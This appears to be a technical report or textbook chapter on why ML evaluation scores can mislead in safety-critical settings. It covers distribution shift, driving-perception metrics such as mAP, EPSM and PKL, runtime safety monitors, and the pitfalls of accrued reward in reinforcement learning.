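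Wrong labels in the training data can make the score misleading in another way. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes models trained on coloured digits, where colour usually matched the label and some labels were wrong. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Among models trained until they fitted even the wrong labels, those that were more accurate on data like the training data were less accurate on the test digits. This reversal disappeared when the training labels were correct or when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong ones. The same reversal appeared in a dataset of satellite images.

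### Models with equal scores

A test score can leave open which of several rules a model has learned, a problem known as underspecification. Compare the pedestrian detector from the start of this section with one that works equally well by day and night:

| | Day | Night | Test set, 5% night | Service, 50% night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 99% | 79% | 98% | 89% |
| Alternative | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

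Separate scores for day and night would show the difference here, but no breakdown helps if the test set lacks the cases on which the models disagree. Suppose colour had matched the label in 85% of examples in the experiment with shapes and colours. A model that used only colour would then have tied with the shape model at 85%. If the link between colour and label were reversed, the shape model would still score 85%, but the colour model would score 15%.

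The rule a model learns can depend on the random values training starts from. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies in which models with similar test scores performed differently on new data. In the paper's own experiments, accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals was a relatively poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital, which stained and imaged its slides differently. A team with several equally scoring models can tell them apart only by testing them on cases chosen to make their outputs differ.

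### Evidence that better models stay better

Shifts often lower every model's score without changing the order much. In the ImageNet replication, AlexNet ranked 64th on both the old and the new images. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line described the relationship well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

Each percentage point gained on the old test set was thus worth slightly more than a point on the new one.

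Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in over 3,000 models and named it accuracy on the line. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy after a shift, using a scale that stretches values near 0% and 100%. For satellite images taken several years later, a straight line explained 98% of the variation between models. For wildlife cameras in new locations, it explained 88% among models already trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among those trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size or training time moved it along the line.

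The computer scientist Moritz Hardt goes further in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, citing a dataset of noisy web images that researchers made as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era models on it, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

Language model rankings are less consistent across benchmarks, partly because the models have had different amounts of training on each kind of task. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) compares 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Rankings transferred poorly between benchmarks when researchers tested the models directly, but became consistent after every model received the same additional training for the task.

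### Where the ranking reverses

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* objects that the pattern appears because popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that would make a shortcut harmful.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found harmful shifts inside the existing benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new images each model classified correctly. They then used a search to select the images on which models with higher original accuracy tended to do worse.

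In the largest case, 1,800 models judged whether chest X-rays from a new hospital system showed any abnormality. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the old X-rays and their accuracy on the new ones was 0.86 across all the new X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about three-quarters of the total. With photographs from a wildlife camera, the correlation was 0.89 across all the images, but −0.77 on a subset of about a sixth of them, which included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots.

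The search was looking for reversals, so these figures show that such groups exist, but not that a hospital will meet them in these proportions. The reversal also held for models that the search had not used, which suggests it is not just an effect of searching. The images are not simply hard ones either, because the most frequently misclassified images gave a correlation near zero. It is less clear which patients are affected. One group of lung-lining conditions was only slightly more common in the X-ray subset (68%) than overall (61%).

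MIT EECS quotes one of the researchers as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. At −0.3, better models tend to do somewhat worse, but the best model need not come last. General-purpose models that handle both images and text showed no reversal, but Salaudeen and colleagues warn against treating this as robustness because those models may have seen all of the images in training.

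### A preserved ranking and an acceptable failure rate

Even a perfectly stable ranking would not settle whether the best model is safe enough. Take two networks for the no-entry sign system, which fails if it misses the sign in 7 of 12 images, and suppose that both miss twice as many images at a new airport. If misses are independent, the results are:

| | Miss rate in test | System failure | Miss rate at new airport | System failure |
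|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better network | 8% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Weaker network | 10% | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% | 3.9 × 10⁻³ |

Both networks met the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ in the test. At the new airport, the better network still fails less often, but its failure rate is five times the limit, and the weaker one's is nearly twenty times. Doubling the miss rate made system failures almost 90 times as frequent for the better network, because the vote among images magnifies any change in that rate.

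The straight line doesn't remove the need for new tests either. Its slope and height differ between shifts, so a developer has to find them by testing several models on labelled cases from the new setting. The developer could use those same cases to measure the chosen model's error rate directly. The line is therefore good evidence for choosing between candidate models, but weak evidence for a safety case.

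### Policies trained in simulators

Engineers often train policies in simulators, where crashes are harmless. The policy learns to act in a simulated world, which may be calmer or simpler than the real one.

The team behind *RL-STPA* simulated a small drone that delivers packages in a forest. After 20 million training steps, they tested how often it could get past a single tree in different winds:

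| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Replacing the single tree with a cluster of three lowered success to 90%, even in still air.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) decided that training had included too little wind and added stages of 3 million steps at each wind level. Success then rose from 55% to 95%, according to their slides, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*. The extra wind may not account for all of the improvement, because the revised training plan also penalised the drone for flying too close to obstacles, and the drone trained for longer. The 55% comes from only 20 flights, so it is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 32% to 77%. The slides don't include the number of flights behind the 95%.

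Success also meant only that the drone reached the far side of the tree. The drone was required to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, but *RL-STPA* reports that it came closer than that even in still air, where its success rate was 100%. (According to the slides, it kept the required distance.) The paper still judges the policy safe in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, which is hard to reconcile with the broken separation rule and the 5% failure rate at that wind speed.

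More varied training helps with conditions that engineers think of and can simulate. A drone trained in steady simulated wind would not be prepared for sudden gusts between trees. The Safety Critical Systems Club distinguishes between an environment that responds wrongly to actions and a badly written reward function, and treats them as separate faults. Small errors in the simulator can grow, because each action affects what the policy meets next. If simulated brakes are too strong, a car's policy will learn to brake late, and on a real road the car will end up closer to other cars than it ever was in training.

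Testing in a second simulator would not reveal errors that both simulators share, such as a wrong model of tyre grip, so developers still need to compare simulated behaviour with measurements from real vehicles.

### Weighting results by the operational profile

An operational profile supplies the weights that a test set's own mix gets wrong. With the drone's original success rates, a company could compare two delivery areas:

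| Wind speed | Success rate | Share of flights, sheltered valley | Share of flights, windy coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% | 10% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 30% | 20% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 20% | 30% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 8% | 30% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 2% | 10% |
| **Expected success** | | **94%** | **79%** |

The shares are invented, and a real company would take them from weather records. It would also need to know how often the drone meets clusters of trees, and whether that happens more often in windy places.

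Dong and colleagues apply the same idea to classifiers at a much finer scale. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and calculate the probability of a wrong output as

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Op}_i\, \lambda_i$$

where $\text{Op}_i$ is the share of real use that falls in cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the classifier's failure rate within that cell. To find $\text{Op}_i$, they fit a smooth distribution to data from operation. To find $\lambda_i$, they draw random inputs within the cell and count the wrong outputs. If only some errors are dangerous, such as reading a red light as green, the assessor can count just those.

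The calculation is simple, but the data must reflect how often different inputs occur in real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that training data often doesn't, because developers collect similar amounts of every class. Each cell must also be small enough that all its inputs have the same correct answer, and the assessor has to know that answer.

Many cells contain no data, so the method takes the classifier's most common output in each of them as correct, on the assumption that the classifier does better than guessing. A classifier that is consistently wrong in an empty cell will therefore appear almost perfect there. This may be one reason for an odd result in the simplest example, a square divided into 62,500 cells. The method estimated an error rate of 0.49%, with an upper confidence bound that was also 0.49%, but the classifier got 1.8% of the test cases wrong.

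Images have far too many possible cells to check every one, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few features, estimate the profile from those, and check only a sample of cells. The result depends on whether the compression preserves the features that matter, such as the low sun in the no-entry example.

Profiles also change, as when a delivery company moves into a new area or starts working nights. The National Academies committee proposes keeping risk below the tolerable level across a range of possible mixes. For the pedestrian detector, if night could make up from 5% to 60% of driving, accuracy would range from 98% down to 87%. Accuracy changes linearly with the share of night driving, so only the two ends need checking. A single model built to cope with every mix may be too cautious to perform well, so the committee suggests research on combining several models or switching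 between them as conditions change.

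## Why detection scores can miss the errors that cause collisions

An operational profile weights each kind of scene by how often a vehicle encounters it, but testers must also decide how much each error within a scene matters. The usual scores for driving perception software, which locates other road users, count a missed car the same whether it is parked far away or about to hit the vehicle.

### How benchmarks score a detector

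A driving detector draws a box around each object it finds, and testers compare these boxes with the true ones, usually drawn by people. The standard measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the size of the region that both boxes cover divided by the size of the region that either covers:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

Here $D$ is the detected box and $G$ is the true box. Benchmarks typically count a detection as a true positive if its IoU is at least 0.5 or 0.7. A detected box that matches no object is a false positive, or phantom, and an object that no box matches is a miss.

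Nobody can count all the places where an object is absent, so there are no true negatives and testers cannot calculate accuracy. They use precision, recall and F1 instead, or a score that covers all confidence thresholds. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision $P$ against recall $R$ for one class of object, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all $N$ classes:

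$$AP_c = \int_0^1 P_c(R)\,dR \qquad\qquad \text{mAP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} AP_c$$

Suppose a scene contains two cars and the detector outputs three boxes. Only the most and least confident boxes are correct. The most confident box alone gives 50% recall at 100% precision. Finding both cars takes all three boxes, which lowers precision to 67%. The average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83.

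nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 annotated 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore, has a more detailed score. Half of the nuScenes Detection Score is mAP, with boxes matched by the distance between their centres instead of by overlap. The other half reflects errors in the position, size, heading, speed and other attributes of the detected objects.

### What the scores leave out

In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) deleted five vehicles at a time from otherwise perfect detections, choosing them by distance in one experiment and by speed in another. The nuScenes score stayed roughly the same regardless of how far away or how fast the missing vehicles were.

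Overlap also ignores the direction of an error. If a detector places the box for a 4.5-metre car 0.7 metres too far away or too close, the IoU is 3.8 / 5.2, or 0.73. Both detections pass a threshold of 0.7, but the box that is too far away could make the vehicle brake too late.

Recall does not measure how long an error lasts. A detector that misses 20 cars for half a second each has the same recall as one that misses a single car for ten seconds. Misses that cluster on one object are far more dangerous than scattered ones, as with the no-entry sign.

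Whether an error matters also depends on the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. Philion and colleagues found several phantom pedestrians in a scene where the vehicle was waiting at a traffic light. These false detections made no difference to what the vehicle should do, although each one lowered precision.

### A missed car on a collision course

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, describe a vehicle that approaches an intersection, fails to detect a car coming from the left, and is hit by it. Over 28 frames, F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while their object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. F1 can stay high because it gives every object equal weight. A detector that finds seven of eight cars and makes no false detections has an F1 of 0.93, whichever car it misses.

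The safety score multiplies two numbers for each object. Criticality, $C$, measures how urgently the vehicle needs to detect it. For another vehicle, it depends mainly on the time to collision, $T$, in seconds:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3(T - 2.5)}}$$

This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Similar curves cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and the criticality is the highest of these values. A pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres always has a criticality of 1, because pedestrians can change direction suddenly.

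Severity, $I$, measures how much harm a collision would do if the vehicle missed the object. The score for a frame combines the products $w = C \times I$, starting with the worst object:

$$S_{\text{obj}} = 1 - \frac{16\,w_0 + 4\,w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + \cdots}{16\,C_0 + 4\,C_1 + C_2 + C_3 + \cdots}$$

To estimate severity, Gamerdinger and colleagues take the probabilities of injury and death from statistical models of real accidents, but the weights of 16 and 4 and the conversions from probability to severity are judgements. For example, a collision with a pedestrian reaches the top severity band only if the chance of death is at least 50%. According to the model they use, an 80-year-old hit at 50 km/h has about a 29% chance of dying, so that collision falls in the band below. An earlier score, from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger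 and colleagues, 2020), relied even more on judgement. It multiplied the result by one of four fixed factors, from 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect to 0 for one that would probably kill someone.

The formula can also hide an error among correct detections. Suppose a detector misses a nearby pedestrian with a severity of 0.9 and finds one other pedestrian just as close. If detected objects add nothing to the numerator, the score is 1 − 14.4/20, or 0.28. If the detector also finds ten more nearby pedestrians, the score rises to 0.52, although the missed pedestrian is in the same danger. The factor of 16 only partly limits this averaging.

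Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the score on 159 scenarios that ended in a collision. F1 averaged 0.97, while the object safety score averaged 0.70. They generated the misses with a statistical model of a sensor, so the results show how the formula behaves but not how often real detectors make such errors. They did not test whether vehicles crash less when their detectors score higher. They also say that the two scores agree in most scenarios. The full metric combines the object score with one for lane detection, which adds more weights to choose.

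### Covering the side that faces the vehicle

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, propose a simpler test that requires a predicted box to fully cover the real object as seen from the vehicle. A box that is too large or too close may cause unnecessary braking, but one that leaves part of the object uncovered may cause a collision.

Their score multiplies two measures. The first is the share of the object that the predicted box covers when seen from the vehicle. The second uses a view from above to compare the box's and the object's distances from the vehicle, at the nearest point and the outermost visible corners, and falls below 1 if the box is farther away than the object. If the back of a car is 10 metres ahead, the second measure is about 0.93 for a box that starts at 10.7 metres and 1 for a box that starts at 9.3 metres.

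A detector could get a perfect coverage score for every object it found by drawing huge boxes. Liao and colleagues therefore average the coverage score with the nuScenes score, which falls when boxes are the wrong size or in the wrong place.

They then checked whether the scores predicted collisions. In a simulated car park, a vehicle with automatic braking drove to its space while a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Liao and colleagues ran 12 camera-based detectors 100 times each and compared their scores with their collision rates. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for the nuScenes score, 0.814 for coverage and 0.925 for the combined score. (All correlations here ignore the sign, since better scores go with fewer collisions.)

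With only 12 detectors, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP and from 0.75 to 0.98 for the combined score. Ten of the 12 detectors were retrained copies of the same model, so the sample provides less evidence than 12 separate designs would.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) compared nine detectors on nuScenes. Some used cameras, some used lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and one, BEVFusion, used both. Camera-based detectors scored far lower than lidar-based ones on the standard measures of box position, but the gap in how well their boxes covered objects was much smaller. BEVFusion and the camera-based PGD both had strong standard scores but covered objects less well than those scores suggested. The comparison measured only boxes, so it doesn't show that cars using those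 two models would crash more.

Liao and colleagues also changed how a detector learns. Their training method gives more weight to the parts of an object closest to the vehicle. In the stronger of two versions, for an object that extends from 8 to 12 metres away, the near edge counts about five times as much as the far edge. They applied it to SparseDrive, a model that learns perception and planning together, and averaged the results of ten training runs:

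| | Standard training | Safety-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.078% |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 52.43% | 51.46% |
| Ordinary overlap | 43.97% | 43.51% |
| Overlap weighted towards the near side | 42.46% | 43.25% |

The collision rate fell by almost 30%, from about 11 to 8 per 10,000, while the standard detection score got slightly worse. A team that used that score to choose between the two models would have picked the one with more collisions. The model planned paths through recorded traffic, so these were not crashes on the road, and other drivers could not react to it.

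The 2026 paper also estimates that roadside sensors could reduce crashes at one intersection from about 5.5 a year to 2.7 by sharing what they detect with vehicles. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions, including a correlation based on the car-park simulation. The formula also uses the random variation in yearly crash counts as if it were the variation between better and worse detectors, so it is very weak evidence.

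### Phantoms and the effort to avoid them

Coverage applies only to objects that the detector finds, and the object safety score concerns real objects that it misses. A phantom detection can also cause harm if the vehicle brakes hard for an object that isn't there and the driver behind is too close. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure both kinds of error by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer.

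Suppose the vehicle is closing on an object at speed $\Delta v$, the distance between them is $R$, and the system takes $t$ seconds to react. If the object's speed is constant, the braking needed to avoid hitting it is

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\, t)}$$

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object 25 metres ahead requires braking of 2.3 m/s², which is fairly gentle. At 10 metres it requires 7.1 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

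Kaul and colleagues score a missed object by the highest braking demand during the miss, using a version of the formula that allows the object to accelerate. They score a phantom by multiplying the average braking by the phantom's duration, which gives a loss of speed. One phantom that lasted 12 seconds and required mild braking of 1.46 m/s² therefore scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. A third measure is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object.

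Kaul and colleagues tested three detection systems on nuScenes and another driving dataset, Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. For cars on nuScenes, the totals were:

| System | Phantoms | Total speed lost to phantoms (m/s) | Missed cars | Total of peak braking demands (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
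| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT, but a vehicle would have lost a third less speed to them. BEVFusion was by far the best on phantoms and the worst on missed cars. A single total would hide that trade-off. The comparison also depends on the confidence threshold, which was very low and the same for all three systems, even though their confidence scores don't mean the same thing.

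The totals are in m/s but do not describe the car's actual motion. The worst phantom scored 200 m/s (720 km/h) because the calculation restarts in each frame from the speed of the recorded car, which never braked for the phantom.

More seriously, the method ignores lanes. It first checks whether the vehicle and the object could collide if both moved within set limits, so it includes cars on the opposite side of the road. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the vehicle's path. A stricter check kept only 2% of missed objects, but it assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are, so it could exclude a car about to turn. Kaul and colleagues recommend the measures for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying that a system is safe.

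### Scoring the change in the plan

Philion and colleagues let a planner determine which errors matter. They trained a neural network on recorded drives to predict where a vehicle will go, given the objects around it. They then ran it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measured the difference between the two predictions. Their score is called the planning KL-divergence, or PKL:

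$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} \sum_x p_\Delta(x)\, \ln\frac{p_\Delta(x)}{q_\Delta(x)}$$

Here $p_\Delta(x)$ is the probability that the vehicle will be at position $x$ after a time $\Delta$, given the true objects, and $q_\Delta(x)$ is the same probability given the detected objects. The predictions extend up to four seconds ahead, and a perfect detector scores 0, according to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024).

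Suppose the planner chooses only between driving on and stopping. Given the true objects, it assigns a 90% probability to driving on. A falsely detected object in the lane reduces that to 10%, which gives a score of 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76. Missing a parked car adds nothing to the score if the probability stays at 90%.

On nuScenes, a leading detector's worst error was a false detection directly in front of the vehicle, which made the truck ahead appear to be reversing. Philion and colleagues also showed people pairs of flawed detections that PKL and the nuScenes score ranked differently, and asked which was more dangerous. In 79% of 730 responses, the choice matched PKL's ranking. The survey covered only 75 scenes, chosen because the two rankings differed, and some comments suggested that participants had not understood the task.

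In *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL correlated somewhat with mAP, but the two metrics responded differently to denser traffic, higher speeds, bends and intersections.

However, the size of a change in the plan doesn't always match the harm it causes. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that PKL assumes the two are directly related, and proposes using the values the planner assigns to its options instead. On an empty road, a vehicle might swerve widely around a falsely detected object without endangering anyone, while in heavy traffic a change of half a metre could cause a crash. PKL also depends on what the planner takes into account. If the planner ignores people on the pavement, failing to detect them doesn't affect the score, which Philion and colleagues recognise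 would be wrong for a taxi looking for its passenger.

### How well the scores predict collisions

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested several of these ideas by letting detectors drive. They connected 16 lidar-based detectors in turn to the same planner in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and sent each along 36 busy routes of about 1.5 kilometres. The table compares their correlations with those from the car park:

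| Score | Correlation with collisions, car park (12 detectors) | Correlation with collisions, CARLA (16 detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 | 0.903 |
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.806 | 0.907 |
| nuScenes score combined with coverage | 0.925 | Not tested |
| Average precision weighted towards near objects | Not tested | 0.955 |
| Average change in the planned path | Not tested | 0.770 |
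| Change in the end point of the planned path | Not tested | 0.653 |

Standard mAP predicted collisions well in CARLA, and better than either planner-based score. Schreier and colleagues therefore caution against relying on planner-based scores alone, although the two they tested measure distances between paths, and neither is PKL. Giving more weight to near objects made mAP better at predicting collisions but worse at predicting overall driving performance, because the weighting favoured cautious vehicles that completed less of their routes.

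The two studies probably disagree about mAP because their detectors differed. Schreier and colleagues tested half-trained and fully trained copies of eight designs, so quality varied widely and almost any sensible score could rank them. Most of the car-park detectors were near-copies of one another, and mAP is less useful for choosing between such similar detectors. The CARLA correlations may also be somewhat too high, because Schreier and colleagues calculated the detection scores from the same drives in which they counted the collisions, whereas a developer usually has scores from a separate set of recordings.

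A correlation as high as 0.955 helps to rank detectors but doesn't show whether the best one is safe enough. Each study also used simulation and a single driving system, and a different planner might depend on other features of the detections.

### Closed-loop tests and separate scores for mission and safety

In a closed-loop test, the detector's outputs control the vehicle, so an error changes what the vehicle encounters next. The vehicle might recover from a brief missed detection, or a small error in position might grow until it causes a crash. Tests on recorded data can't show either outcome, because the recorded vehicle follows the same path whatever the detector outputs.

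The difference matters even more for a policy that controls the whole drive. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that errors on recorded data were an even worse predictor of such policies' closed-loop performance than earlier work had found. Giving more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in the CARLA simulator. The paper also found an improvement with a small-scale vehicle in the real world.

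Closed-loop tests are slow. Schreier and colleagues needed three days on one graphics processor to test a single detector on all the routes, but about four minutes to calculate its detection scores. It makes sense to use the scores to discard weak detectors and then run closed-loop tests only on the rest.

A closed-loop test still needs a score, and a single score for progress and safety can hide a trade-off between them. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* uses separate mission and safety rewards to judge a runtime monitor, which checks a detector's output and stops the vehicle when it detects a likely error. Testers add up each reward over the rest of the drive and compare the averages. Safety gain is how much the monitor improves safety, and residual hazard is how far safety still falls short of what a perfect detector would achieve. Availability cost is the mission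 reward lost because of the monitor.

In one test in CARLA, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars in front of a vehicle with automatic braking. The team ran the scenario 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, glare or rain in the camera image. They then scored the same monitor in two ways:

| | Matching alerts to detector errors | Running the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
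| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

When scored frame by frame, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors and rarely raised a false alarm. In the full driving scenario, it prevented only about four of eight accidents and cut driving time by 80%. A false alarm affects a single frame in the first evaluation but stops the vehicle for the rest of the run in the second. With so few accidents, the true share prevented could be much higher or lower. The simulation also assumed that the vehicle could stop instantly, which would make late alerts look more useful than they are.

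The same paper describes a monitor for a drone that must make an emergency landing away from roads and buildings. The monitor rejected about 80% of the unsafe landing zones that the drone's main model proposed. But when the researchers compared where the drone would land with and without the monitor, they found that it removed only about a third of the hazard. The 80% figure doesn't account for false alarms, in which the monitor rejects a safe zone and can leave the drone with nowhere safe to land.

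## How accrued reward scores a policy and what the sum hides

When a learned policy controls a whole vehicle, testers have no bounding boxes or labels to check it against, so they usually rely on accrued reward. Because this is a sum, gains in one place can offset losses in another. A policy that occasionally crashes can outscore one that never does, even when the test is run and scored correctly.

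### From test runs to a score

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with safety limits, follows a typical procedure. It trains a policy for 500 million steps, runs the finished policy for 128 test episodes, and averages the total reward per episode. It repeats the process with ten random seeds and averages the results. For comparison, it also trains a baseline with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety.

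In one of their tasks, Point Goal, a small robot moves from goal to goal in an arena that contains hazards. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = \alpha_{\text{dist}}\,(d_{t-1} - d_t) + \alpha_{\text{goal}}\, n_t$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the current goal, $n_t$ is the number of goals reached in that step, and the two $\alpha$s are fixed weights. On the way to a goal, the distance terms add up to the starting distance minus the final one, because everything in between cancels. A robot that drives through a hazard therefore earns as much for the trip as one that goes around it, and it can start on the next goal sooner.

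In one episode, the PPO robot went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. A robot trained with CRPO, a method that takes safety into account, went around most of them and reached 31. Anyone comparing only rewards would choose the PPO robot. Tomilin and colleagues also count contact with hazards separately, which averages 100 per episode for PPO and 25 for CRPO.

### Training rewards and operational figures

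People who run a system need to know what it achieves in units they can use, which a reward total rarely provides. Loon, which supplied internet access from high-altitude balloons, is one of the better cases. Its balloons could not steer sideways, so they had to rise or sink to find a wind blowing the right way. In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to keep a balloon near its station.

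*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric looney tunes using RL*, a set of notes by tkukurin (2020), describes a training reward of 1 for each step within 50 km of the station. The operational metric was the share of time spent within the same 50 km. The trade publication AI Business reports that the learned policy achieved 55.1%, compared with 40.5% for the earlier controller, a difference of about three and a half hours a day.

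The reward and the operational figure measure almost the same thing here, but the operational figure is much more useful because it is in hours and has a sensible comparison. X's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that Loon wanted to steer better than the human-designed algorithms it was already using. The figure is still an average, so a fleet in which every balloon spends 55% of each day in range would score the same as one in which 55% of the balloons never leave and the rest never arrive. In the second fleet, customers who depend on the missing balloons would have no service.

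*LeLaR* (2025) describes the first demonstration in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, the component that turns a satellite to face a commanded direction. The controller ran on InnoCube, a small satellite launched in January 2025. A satellite's operator usually wants to know how many degrees off target it points, but a reward total doesn't give that angle. A slow turn followed by a steady hold could accrue as much reward as a quick turn followed by a wobble.

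The angle also needs checking because, during the experiments, the satellite calculated its relative attitude only by adding up gyroscope readings, without using its external sun sensors. Any slow gyroscope drift would affect both the controller's input and any pointing error calculated from the same readings.

### A rare collision in the average

Suppose policy A earns 10 in every episode. Policy B takes more risks and earns 12 in 999 episodes out of 1,000, but in the remaining one it has a collision and earns −100. B's average is

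$$\frac{999 \times 12 - 100}{1{,}000} = 11.888$$

B wins comfortably. For A to win, the episode with the collision would have to score below −1,988.

In general, if collisions happen with probability $p$, B loses only when the collision episode scores below

$$12 - \frac{2}{p}$$

The penalty therefore has to grow as collisions become rarer. At one collision in a million episodes, it would have to be about two million points. If −100 reflected how bad a collision is compared with a gain of two points, B would be the better policy, and people do accept small risks for everyday benefits. But a designer who picked −100 because it looked large next to 12 has unintentionally let 56 gains of two points offset one collision.

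Choosing a very large penalty causes other problems. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), which introduces a training method of that name, points out that large penalty coefficients can amplify errors in the estimates a policy learns from. Poorly tuned penalties produce policies that either keep breaking the limit or become too cautious to be useful.

The collision penalty affects the score only if a collision happens during the test. B has an 88% chance of having no collisions in 128 episodes, and it then scores exactly 12, however large the penalty is.

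### Discounting later harm

Training usually maximises a discounted sum, in which each reward counts for slightly less than the one before:

$$G_\gamma = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ keeps the total finite in tasks with no fixed end, but it also shrinks later penalties. With a common value of 0.99, a collision at step 500 is weighted by $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066. A penalty of 100 at that step therefore counts as about 0.66, compared with the full 100 at the start.

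Looking 500 steps ahead covers more or less time depending on how often the controller acts. In the Point Goal task, it acts every 0.008 seconds, so 500 steps take only four simulated seconds.

The effect is less severe for dangers that the policy can avoid at the last moment. Ten steps before a collision, the penalty counts for 90% of its nominal value, so the policy still has a reason to brake if braking then is enough. The effect is a bigger problem when the policy must act early. A heavy vehicle that needs 300 steps to stop has to give up speed when the penalty counts for only 5% of its nominal value.

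Tomilin and colleagues train with a discount factor of 0.99 but report undiscounted totals, so the reported score differs slightly from what the policy learned to maximise. Discounting can also determine whether a policy meets a safety limit. If a policy incurs a cost of 0.1 at each of 1,000 steps, its undiscounted cost is 100 and its discounted cost is about 10, so it meets a limit of 25 only if costs are discounted.

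### A score with no natural safe level

Unlike accuracy, which runs from 0 to 100%, accrued reward has no fixed scale, so a score of 10 can only be interpreted by comparing it with another score.

Researchers often compare a policy with the best possible one. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of nine industrial planning problems, such as running power stations and blending chemicals. It allows a precise comparison because conventional optimisation software finds the best solution. The paper counts a problem as solved to "reasonable optimality" if a policy's reward is within 35% of the optimum and its safety cost is below 25.

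Such percentages depend on where the reward scale sets zero. If the best possible policy averages 15, policy A's average of 10 is 67% of the optimum. Adding 100 points to every episode changes A's score to 110 out of 115, or 96%, with the same behaviour. The problem is less serious in *SafeOR-Gym*, where most of the reward represents money and zero has a meaning, but robot tasks rarely have such a scale.

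*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a policy's distance from the optimum doesn't show whether the policy does good or harm. The paper proposes comparing the policy's expected value with the baseline value, which is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. Suppose human couriers would average 11 on the scale used for A and B. Replacing them with B would make things better, but replacing them with A would make things worse. If the couriers would average 5, either policy would be an improvement. Waymo's comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers follows the same logic.

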